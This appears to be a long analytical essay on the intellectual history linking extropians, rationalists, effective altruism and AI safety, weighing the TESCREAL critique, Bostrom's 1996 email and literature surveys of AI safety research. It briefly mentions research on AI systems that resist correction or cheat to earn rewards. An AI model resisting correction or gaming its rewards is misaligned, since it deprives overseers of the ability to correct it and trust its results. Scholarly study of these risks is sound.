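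Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. One bill before Congress would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would then have to justify each release, whereas More had tried to place the burden of proof on regulators.

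## How the history is told, and the TESCREAL argument

Journalists, former extropians, academics and critics had been writing the history of effective altruism for years before US officials attacked it in September 2026. These writers mostly name the same people, but they disagree about where the story begins, how much one mailing list caused, and whether the list's members deserve credit or blame.

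### One mailing list or a century of transhumanism

The journalist and novelist Jon Evans wrote a popular version of this history in seven parts. *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* traced effective altruism, the AI risk movement, "bizarre cults" and Bitcoin to Yudkowsky joining the extropians' mailing list as a teenager in the nineties. In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 4*, Evans asked whether effective altruism was about helping as many people as possible or about saving trillions of future people from AI, and noted that some supporters answer "both". Yudkowsky's arrival helps explain the AI risk movement, but it cannot explain Bitcoin, whose one well-documented source, hashcash, came from a cypherpunk, or the research on cognitive bias, which came from academic psychology.

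Former members make even larger claims. On Roots of Progress, Max More wrote that people in his community "created Bitcoin, developed AI and neural nets, and many other things". Nobody knows who created Bitcoin, and Frank Rosenblatt was building neural networks in the 1950s, thirty years before the first issue of *Extropy*. *The Future Is Extropian* (Axios, 2025) is an admiring essay by a blogger, not the news site of that name. It credits the extropians with a single lineage running through Bitcoin, rationalism and the study of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanently ruined future).

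Critics who blame the extropians for the present exaggerate their importance, as admirers do, because both want them to have been important. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* describes the extropians as anarchists who saw the Food and Drug Administration as their "greatest enemy". It also claims that Nakamoto sent the Bitcoin paper to Finney, Szabo and Dai. Nakamoto did write to Dai, but probably did not know of Szabo's work.

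Academic historians start much earlier. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) begins with two British socialists of the 1920s, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Haldane expected babies to grow in artificial wombs, and Bernal imagined colonies in hollowed-out asteroids and brains linked by electricity into a single mind. Both hoped for the end of capitalism. Bell and Taillandier then follow transhumanism through Julian Huxley and FM-2030 to More and Bostrom. Over that period, the movement's centre shifted from Britain to the United States and its politics from socialism to liberalism, while computing joined biology among the technologies transhumanists favoured.

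Bell and Taillandier worked from published books, FM-2030's papers and the extropians' archive. They found that transhumanists of all kinds trusted a scientific or economic elite to lead and cared more about changing human nature than about designing better institutions. But transhumanists disagreed so deeply that Bell and Taillandier call transhumanism an "ideological constellation". Taillandier's earlier paper, *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), had distinguished three transhumanist ideas of the future, which she called Promethean, spontaneous and scalar.

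Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, describes effective altruism as a deliberate disguise, "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In 2002 the transhumanist James Hughes advised his colleagues to drop their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and stress safety and fairness. Gleiberman argues that they did so, and that warning about a technology while promoting it protected them from criticism.

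Her best evidence is the Singularity Institute's early fundraising. In 2002, years before effective altruism had a name, the institute asked what would become the movement's central question: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" Her explanation of the turn to safety fits the dates less well, because Yudkowsky had already published *Creating Friendly AI* when Hughes gave his advice. It is also hard to see why Yudkowsky now wants governments to ban the technology if his warnings were a way to get it built.

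Other critics write for a general audience. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker argues that space colonies, immortality and superhuman AI are far less plausible than their promoters believe. His argument does not depend on who first proposed these ideas. In *What is TESCREALism?*, Morris describes the discussion of AI's existential risk as "substantially Peter Thiel-funded". Thiel was an important early donor to the Singularity Institute, but he supplied under 3% of its large gifts.

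| Account | Where it begins | Main evidence | What it explains poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans | The extropians' list in the 1990s | Careers of well-known members | Crypto anarchy, which is older than the list, and the psychology of bias |
| More and Axios | The extropians of 1988 | Memory and lists of famous subscribers | Inventors outside the group, and some 2,000 subscribers who mostly stayed obscure |
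| Bell and Taillandier | British socialists of the 1920s | Books, personal papers and list messages | The rationalists, since none of the six thinkers it follows was one |
| Gleiberman | The extropians, then a change of image around 2002 | Strategy papers and appeals to donors | Why some of the supposed promoters want a ban |

### Gebru and Torres's argument

The most influential critical account is known by the acronym "TESCREAL", which Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru is a computer scientist who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres is a philosopher who used to be a longtermist. Longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Modern cosmists look forward to intelligence spreading through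 the universe, a view that Ben Goertzel did most to promote.

Their paper, published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, is about the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. They studied the writings of leading figures, investigative journalism about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. Their argument has four main steps.

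1. The seven ideologies share people and origins.
2. They carry on the ideals of eugenics, the attempt to improve the human stock by controlling who has children.
3. They drive the race to build AGI.
4. Researchers should therefore give up that race and build systems with a definite purpose.

### Shared people, separate beliefs

The first step is the easiest to support. Yudkowsky was an extropian and a singularitarian before he founded LessWrong. Bostrom went from the extropians' list to the World Transhumanist Association and then wrote papers that longtermists rely on. Goertzel belonged to the extropians' circle before he wrote about cosmism. According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

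The best-known reply is Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan grants that the label can help an outsider. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about nearly everything in AI policy, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections and free speech would be obvious to a medieval peasant.

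But two people can argue from the same assumptions without belonging to the same movement. Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who accepts one of the ideologies as accepting them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist but was apparently great friends with them. Hughes, the transhumanist who had recommended a change of image, co-wrote an essay dismissing TESCREAL as a left-wing conspiracy theory.

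Gebru and Torres anticipated part of this. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper, quotes their concession that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews". This concession answers Habryka's joke but weakens the idea of a bundle. Effective altruism also grew out of Peter Singer's writing on global poverty and out of charity evaluators such as GiveWell, whose founders disagreed with the Singularity Institute for years.

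The politics are even harder to combine. Max More wanted to replace the state with markets and private contracts. Bostrom has written about a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, as one way to protect humanity from its own inventions. Bell and Taillandier include both men in one history, but a reader could not tell from the word "transhumanist" alone whether someone wanted no government or a world authority. The movements do share people and origins, but readers can infer much less about a member's beliefs from this than a common label suggests.

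### Eugenics and Bostrom's email

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. Francis Galton began the first in the nineteenth century, and its supporters encouraged some people to have children and prevented others from doing so. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to offer improvements within a single generation. They link the two through transhumanism. Huxley, who popularised the word, was a eugenicist who became president of the British Eugenics Society. Haldane attacked eugenicists who used biology to excuse inequality, but he too wanted to prevent the "inevitably inefficient one per cent" from being born.

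The most direct link to the extropians is FM-2030, a founding member of the Extropy Institute. In 1973 he proposed a World Child Center, sponsored by the United Nations, to "decrease the quantity and increase the quality of newborn life". He called it "primitive" to leave such decisions to individuals. Max More rejected that part of FM-2030's programme because he thought individuals should decide for themselves how to change their bodies and minds.

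Bostrom took a middle position, wanting parents to have wide freedom to choose their children's genes while the state subsidised beneficial changes and banned harmful ones. In 2002 he listed "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less talented people would have more children, among the risks to humanity, although he expected other developments to overtake such a slow process. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* reports that critics consider this concern eugenicist.

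Transhumanists inherited the eugenicists' hope of improving human abilities through biology, but most rejected the compulsion that was responsible for eugenics' worst crimes. The most damaging part of the charge is that they also inherited the habit of ranking groups of people. Critics most often cite Bostrom's email as evidence for this.

Bostrom sent the email to the extropians' list in 1996, while he was a student in London, as part of a discussion about offensive ways of speaking. He wrote that Black people are "more stupid" than white people. Cherwell, Oxford's student newspaper, quotes his next comment as, "I like that sentence and think it is true." He then used a racial slur to illustrate how most people would hear such a remark.

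In January 2023 Bostrom learned that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing messages, and he published the email himself. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting, denied that it represented his views "then or now", and said he had apologised for it within 24 hours. He blamed unequal access to education, nutrition and health care for some differences in cognitive skills. He wrote that whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was not his area, and he left that debate to others. He denied supporting eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". In August 2023 Oxford University closed an investigation, telling him "we do not consider you to be a racist" and finding his apology sincere.

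Effective altruists argued about the apology on their own forum. One critic, in *Does EA understand how to apologize for things?*, called it one of the worst apologies they had ever seen and mocked its "unrelated tangent about eugenics". Commenters on *A Personal Response to Nick Bostrom's “Apology for an Old Email”* disagreed about the passage on genes. One found the apology defensive, while another asked whether it was Bostrom's job "to lie about his view of an ambiguous evidence base".

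The email shows that an important member of the movement wrote a racist message and felt able to send it to the list. It is one of about 130,000 messages in the public archive, so it is weak evidence about the average subscriber. Gebru and Torres also quote similar statements by other leading figures, and they point to support for Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and IQ, and to a general preoccupation with intelligence. These examples show that the attitude exists in the movement. But anyone who searches decades of online argument for offensive remarks will find some, so they would need a survey or a systematic sample to show that the attitude is "widespread", as DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* puts it.

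Silva and Oduro (2026) tried a more systematic test in *Whose Safety?*, using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race and none made it a central subject. They conclude that this neglect is "not an accident" and attribute it to the field's intellectual roots, citing Gebru and Torres.

AI safety research does neglect race, but the count cannot establish why. Silva and Oduro put each paper in exactly one category and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial harm would rarely have counted as safety. Race is also a rare subject elsewhere in AI research. They found 254 papers focused on it, 55% of them at three small ethics conferences. The other 114 or so were among 67,582 papers at the large technical conferences, or 0.17%. At that rate, about four of the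 2,182 safety papers would have focused on race. None did, but most of the neglect seems to be common to the whole discipline, including the large majority of researchers with no connection to the extropians.

### Who drives the race

The third step is about causes. Gebru and Torres name Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and Andreessen as rich men who accept some of these ideologies or their picture of the future, and estimate that they have put "tens of billions of dollars" into the bundle. Charity alone can hardly account for that much, since Coefficient Giving's roughly $8 billion in grants falls well short of it and a large part went to causes such as global health. The estimate probably includes investments in AI companies, from which the investors also hoped to profit.

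Believers in these ideologies did help to start some of these companies. Thiel invested early in DeepMind, and Tallinn in Anthropic. They had more influence than the sums suggest because they invested before the companies could make money.

But people wanted to build such machines long before any of this. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart write in *Unsocial Intelligence* that dreams of matching human intelligence "have shaped the field of AI since its inception" in the 1950s. The philosopher Seth Lazar objected that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and ignores the other strands in AI's history. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which answers the complaint about tone but not the one about history. Even without the extropians, somebody would probably have tried to build general AI once computers became powerful enough, though perhaps some years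 later and with less talk of extinction.

A further difficulty is that many of the people in the bundle want to slow AI down or stop it. Gebru and Torres answer that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin", because both make the technology seem immensely powerful and so attract money and talent. This fits Anthropic, whose leaders warn of catastrophe while building the technology, better than it fits MIRI, which now campaigns for limits on AI development. If support for AI and opposition to it both count as driving the AI race, no behaviour could count against the theory. To make it testable, Gebru and Torres could separate AI's supporters from its opponents and estimate whether the warnings have attracted more investment than they have deterred.

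### Reasons to reject AGI

Gebru and Torres also oppose AGI because it cannot be fully tested, an objection that does not depend on the history. Engineers test a product against its purpose. For example, they can run a program that looks for tumours on thousands of scans with known diagnoses, count its mistakes and decide whether doctors should use it. A system meant to do everything has no complete list of tasks, so nobody can design tests that cover all its uses. Gebru and Torres add that these systems consume huge resources, and that talk of future extinction lets companies avoid responsibility for harm they are already causing to workers and users.

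The point about testing is a strong objection to any company that declares a general system safe without qualification, but a weaker argument for never building one. Engineers cannot test a general-purpose computer on every program either, but they can test it for particular faults, and its owners can restrict what it does. How much that helps depends on how much damage could result from a failure that the tests missed. Yudkowsky would agree that nobody can yet verify the safety of a very capable general system, and he also wants people to stop building them. He and Torres favor similar policies, although Torres considers his ideology dangerous. So a reader can accept the fourth step and reject the other three, or accept the history and still think that AGI is worth building.

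Brennan points out that Torres has supported a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, while criticising Yudkowsky for proposing a treaty that would permit military strikes on countries that break it. Brennan doubts that anybody could enforce a ban without some threat of force. Torres has also written in favour of slowing or completely halting "further technological innovation". Brennan allows that this may be an overstatement but takes it literally for the sake of argument. She replies that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, compared with 96% today. This is a fair criticism of the sentence, but it does not apply to the 2024 paper, which recommends building AI for specific purposes.

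### Whether longtermism is dangerous in practice

Torres's main fear is that people who believe in a future paradise will sacrifice the living to reach it. The arithmetic behind the fear comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", which Gleiberman discusses at length. Bostrom calculated that settling our part of the universe one second earlier would make room for more than 10²⁹ additional lives. He concluded that reducing extinction risk matters even more than speed. If a settled universe would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of its value, the same expected loss as one percentage point of extinction risk.

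People can use numbers this large to justify almost anything. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average, it saves 8,000 lives if we count only the 8 billion people alive now, but 10 billion if we count 10¹⁶ people who could live in the future. Someone who took the second figure literally might accept terrible harm to carry out the project.

Brennan replies that longtermists do not behave this way. Philosophers in the movement treat such cases as paradoxes to solve, and members talk about "getting off the crazy train", or refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Their large funders also support charities for people alive today. Those who worry about AI generally think the danger is large and near, so their concern does not depend on trillions of possible future people. Brennan adds that longtermism should make people care more about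 climate change, since the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that it will cause extinction at one in a thousand. On that figure, Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts.

This is mostly convincing, but it proves less about climate change than Brennan suggests. Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at one in ten, a hundred times his estimate for climate change, so a longtermist who trusts both figures will still give climate change a much lower priority. Brennan also admits that members have no principled rule for when to stop following an argument, and that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on conclusions that most moral philosophers only discuss. That is a reason to watch what they do, even if most of them have done nothing extreme.

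### When an idea's origin counts against it

Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is called the genetic fallacy. Galton developed statistical correlation while studying heredity, and researchers of every political view now use it, including those who study racial discrimination. They can check that a correlation is calculated correctly without knowing anything about Galton.

Where a claim came from matters when people cannot check it directly and have to rely on whoever makes it. Nobody can yet observe what a superhuman AI would do, so outsiders depend partly on the judgement of experts. Agreement among a hundred researchers who fear AI adds a great deal to Yudkowsky's original argument if they reached that view separately, but little if they all got it from reading him at the age of 20. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop modern neural networks, has called AI that surpasses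 people a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. He came from academic research, so his opinion is better evidence than that of one more LessWrong reader, though he could still be wrong.

Origins also matter when a value judgement has survived along with an idea. If early eugenicists ranked people's worth by intelligence and a modern writer does the same, the history can help readers recognise the assumption. The objection to the modern writer is still that the ranking is wrong, regardless of where it came from.

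Finally, a group's origins can explain why it never asked certain questions. People recruited through science fiction and probability theory may overlook harms that a social worker or a trade unionist would see at once. This is probably the most useful form of Gebru and Torres's argument, since it gives a reason to bring other people into the field without implying that the questions already under study are foolish.

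The test gives mixed results for the fear of superhuman AI. Samuel Butler and I. J. Good expressed this fear long before the extropians existed, so discrediting the extropians would not refute it. The belief that catastrophe is nearly certain is more open to doubt, because it is concentrated among people who learned from one another.

### AI safety's other roots

Not everyone who works on AI safety belongs to this history. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) place the field in the tradition of engineers who make aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. They searched two academic databases on 1 November 2023 and followed references from 11 influential papers. This produced 2,783 candidate papers, of which they selected 383.

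They sorted the papers by type of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred image that a program misreads. Others covered people who deliberately fool a system, robots that try dangerous actions while learning, and models whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, was the closest to Yudkowsky's interests and included the theoretical work on machines that resist correction or cheat to earn their rewards.

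The search terms partly determined the result. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in much work in statistics and engineering by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. They left out LessWrong and the related AI Alignment Forum, and they acknowledge that the review may have missed important work by AI companies. The rationalists' influence would be easiest to find in these places.

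Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, instead trace the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose concerns other researchers turned into a technical programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). That paper, with Dario Amodei as first author, set out five problems, including side effects, cheating for rewards, and supervising systems that do more than people can check. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that publications had grown steadily since 2016, though they suggest the spread of machine learning was part of the reason.

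| Study | Papers | What counts as safety | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383, found by November 2023 | Safety, robustness and alignment at every stage of a system's life | Most work resembles ordinary safety engineering |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442, from 2020 to 2025 | Papers that match a list of 114 safety terms | 83% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics |
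| Silva and Oduro | 69,290, of which 2,182 on safety | Work on aligning, inspecting or securing highly capable systems | Safety grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers in five years |

Roytburg and Miller measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who co-wrote papers. More than 85% of the connections between the two communities came from 5% of the papers, so the communities are linked mainly through a few people. The division is less complete than these figures suggest, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

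The studies conflict mainly because they define safety differently. The rationalists and related communities did much to make the control of superhuman AI a subject of research. Computer scientists and engineers would have worked on reliable image recognition and secure software without them. Critics who dismiss all AI safety as extropian ideology are therefore also dismissing much ordinary engineering, while defenders who point to that engineering have not answered criticism of the research on controlling superhuman AI.

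### The "cult" charge

Evans and Morris use the word "cult", and Duncan writes that former participants described psychological workshops as coercive. Duncan also describes the winter festival as a religious service in all but name. Its founder, Raymond Arnold, first held it in 2011 for nineteen friends in a New York flat and has called himself a "village priest". In reply to the comparison with religion, Brennan points out that atheists sought purpose in improving the world at least as early as the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

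A cult, in the usual sense, has a leader who controls members' lives and makes it hard to leave. The wider community does not fit that description, despite its songs and shared fear of catastrophe. Hanson has disagreed with Yudkowsky in public since 1998, and LessWrong published Karnofsky's long attack on Yudkowsky's institute. Most of the site's surveyed readers had never visited the community in California. Some small groups around the community came much closer to fitting the description.

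The gravest case is the Zizians, named after the pseudonym of their central figure, Ziz. They had been in contact with rationalist organisations but turned against them, and in 2019 several protested at a CFAR reunion. Duncan describes them as a "splinter sect" that lived on tugboats and whose members have links to six deaths. Two of the six dead belonged to the group, so the figure does not mean that its members killed six people.

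A handful of people cannot represent a movement with thousands of followers. Brennan similarly argues, about Bankman-Fried, that every large movement includes some people who do evil things. But the Zizians took the community's arguments to extremes, which is the danger Brennan sees in people who act on abstract ethics. Their case gives rationalist organisations a reason to look out for isolated groups with a dominant leader, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

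### After Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on the training that makes large models capable. According to Duncan, he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, forfeiting them. His message was viewed more than a hundred million times within a day. Evan Hubinger, who agreed with it, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Over two dozen members of Congress called for action, and Elon Musk called the affair a "psy-op".

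Duncan responded with a history of the rationalists, arguing that nobody could judge the warning without understanding the people who gave it. That is only partly right, because Coxon had made two claims. The first was that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. Coxon had worked with them, Hubinger confirmed that he believed it himself, and Coxon's decision to give up valuable shares is good evidence that he was sincere. Coxon's background matters only to his second claim, that the danger is real. If he and Hubinger had both learned to fear AI from the same writers, their agreement would be weaker evidence of the danger than if they had reached the conclusion separately.

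Josh Marshall came close to this position on Talking Points Memo on 17 September. He admitted that he lacked the expertise to judge the technology, but said it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many of the people predicting doom came from a movement whose ideas he thought absurd.

However, Marshall's specific complaint, about the movement's interest in extinctions centuries or even millions of years away, did not apply to Coxon, who was warning about the end of the decade. Most people alive today expect to be alive then, so someone who gives no weight to future generations has as much reason as a longtermist to find out whether Coxon was right.

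People have used the same history to support opposite policies. Gebru and Torres argue against building AGI by connecting AI safety with extropianism and eugenics. The Pentagon's attack on effective altruism, if Forlini interpreted it correctly, would leave companies freer to build AGI.
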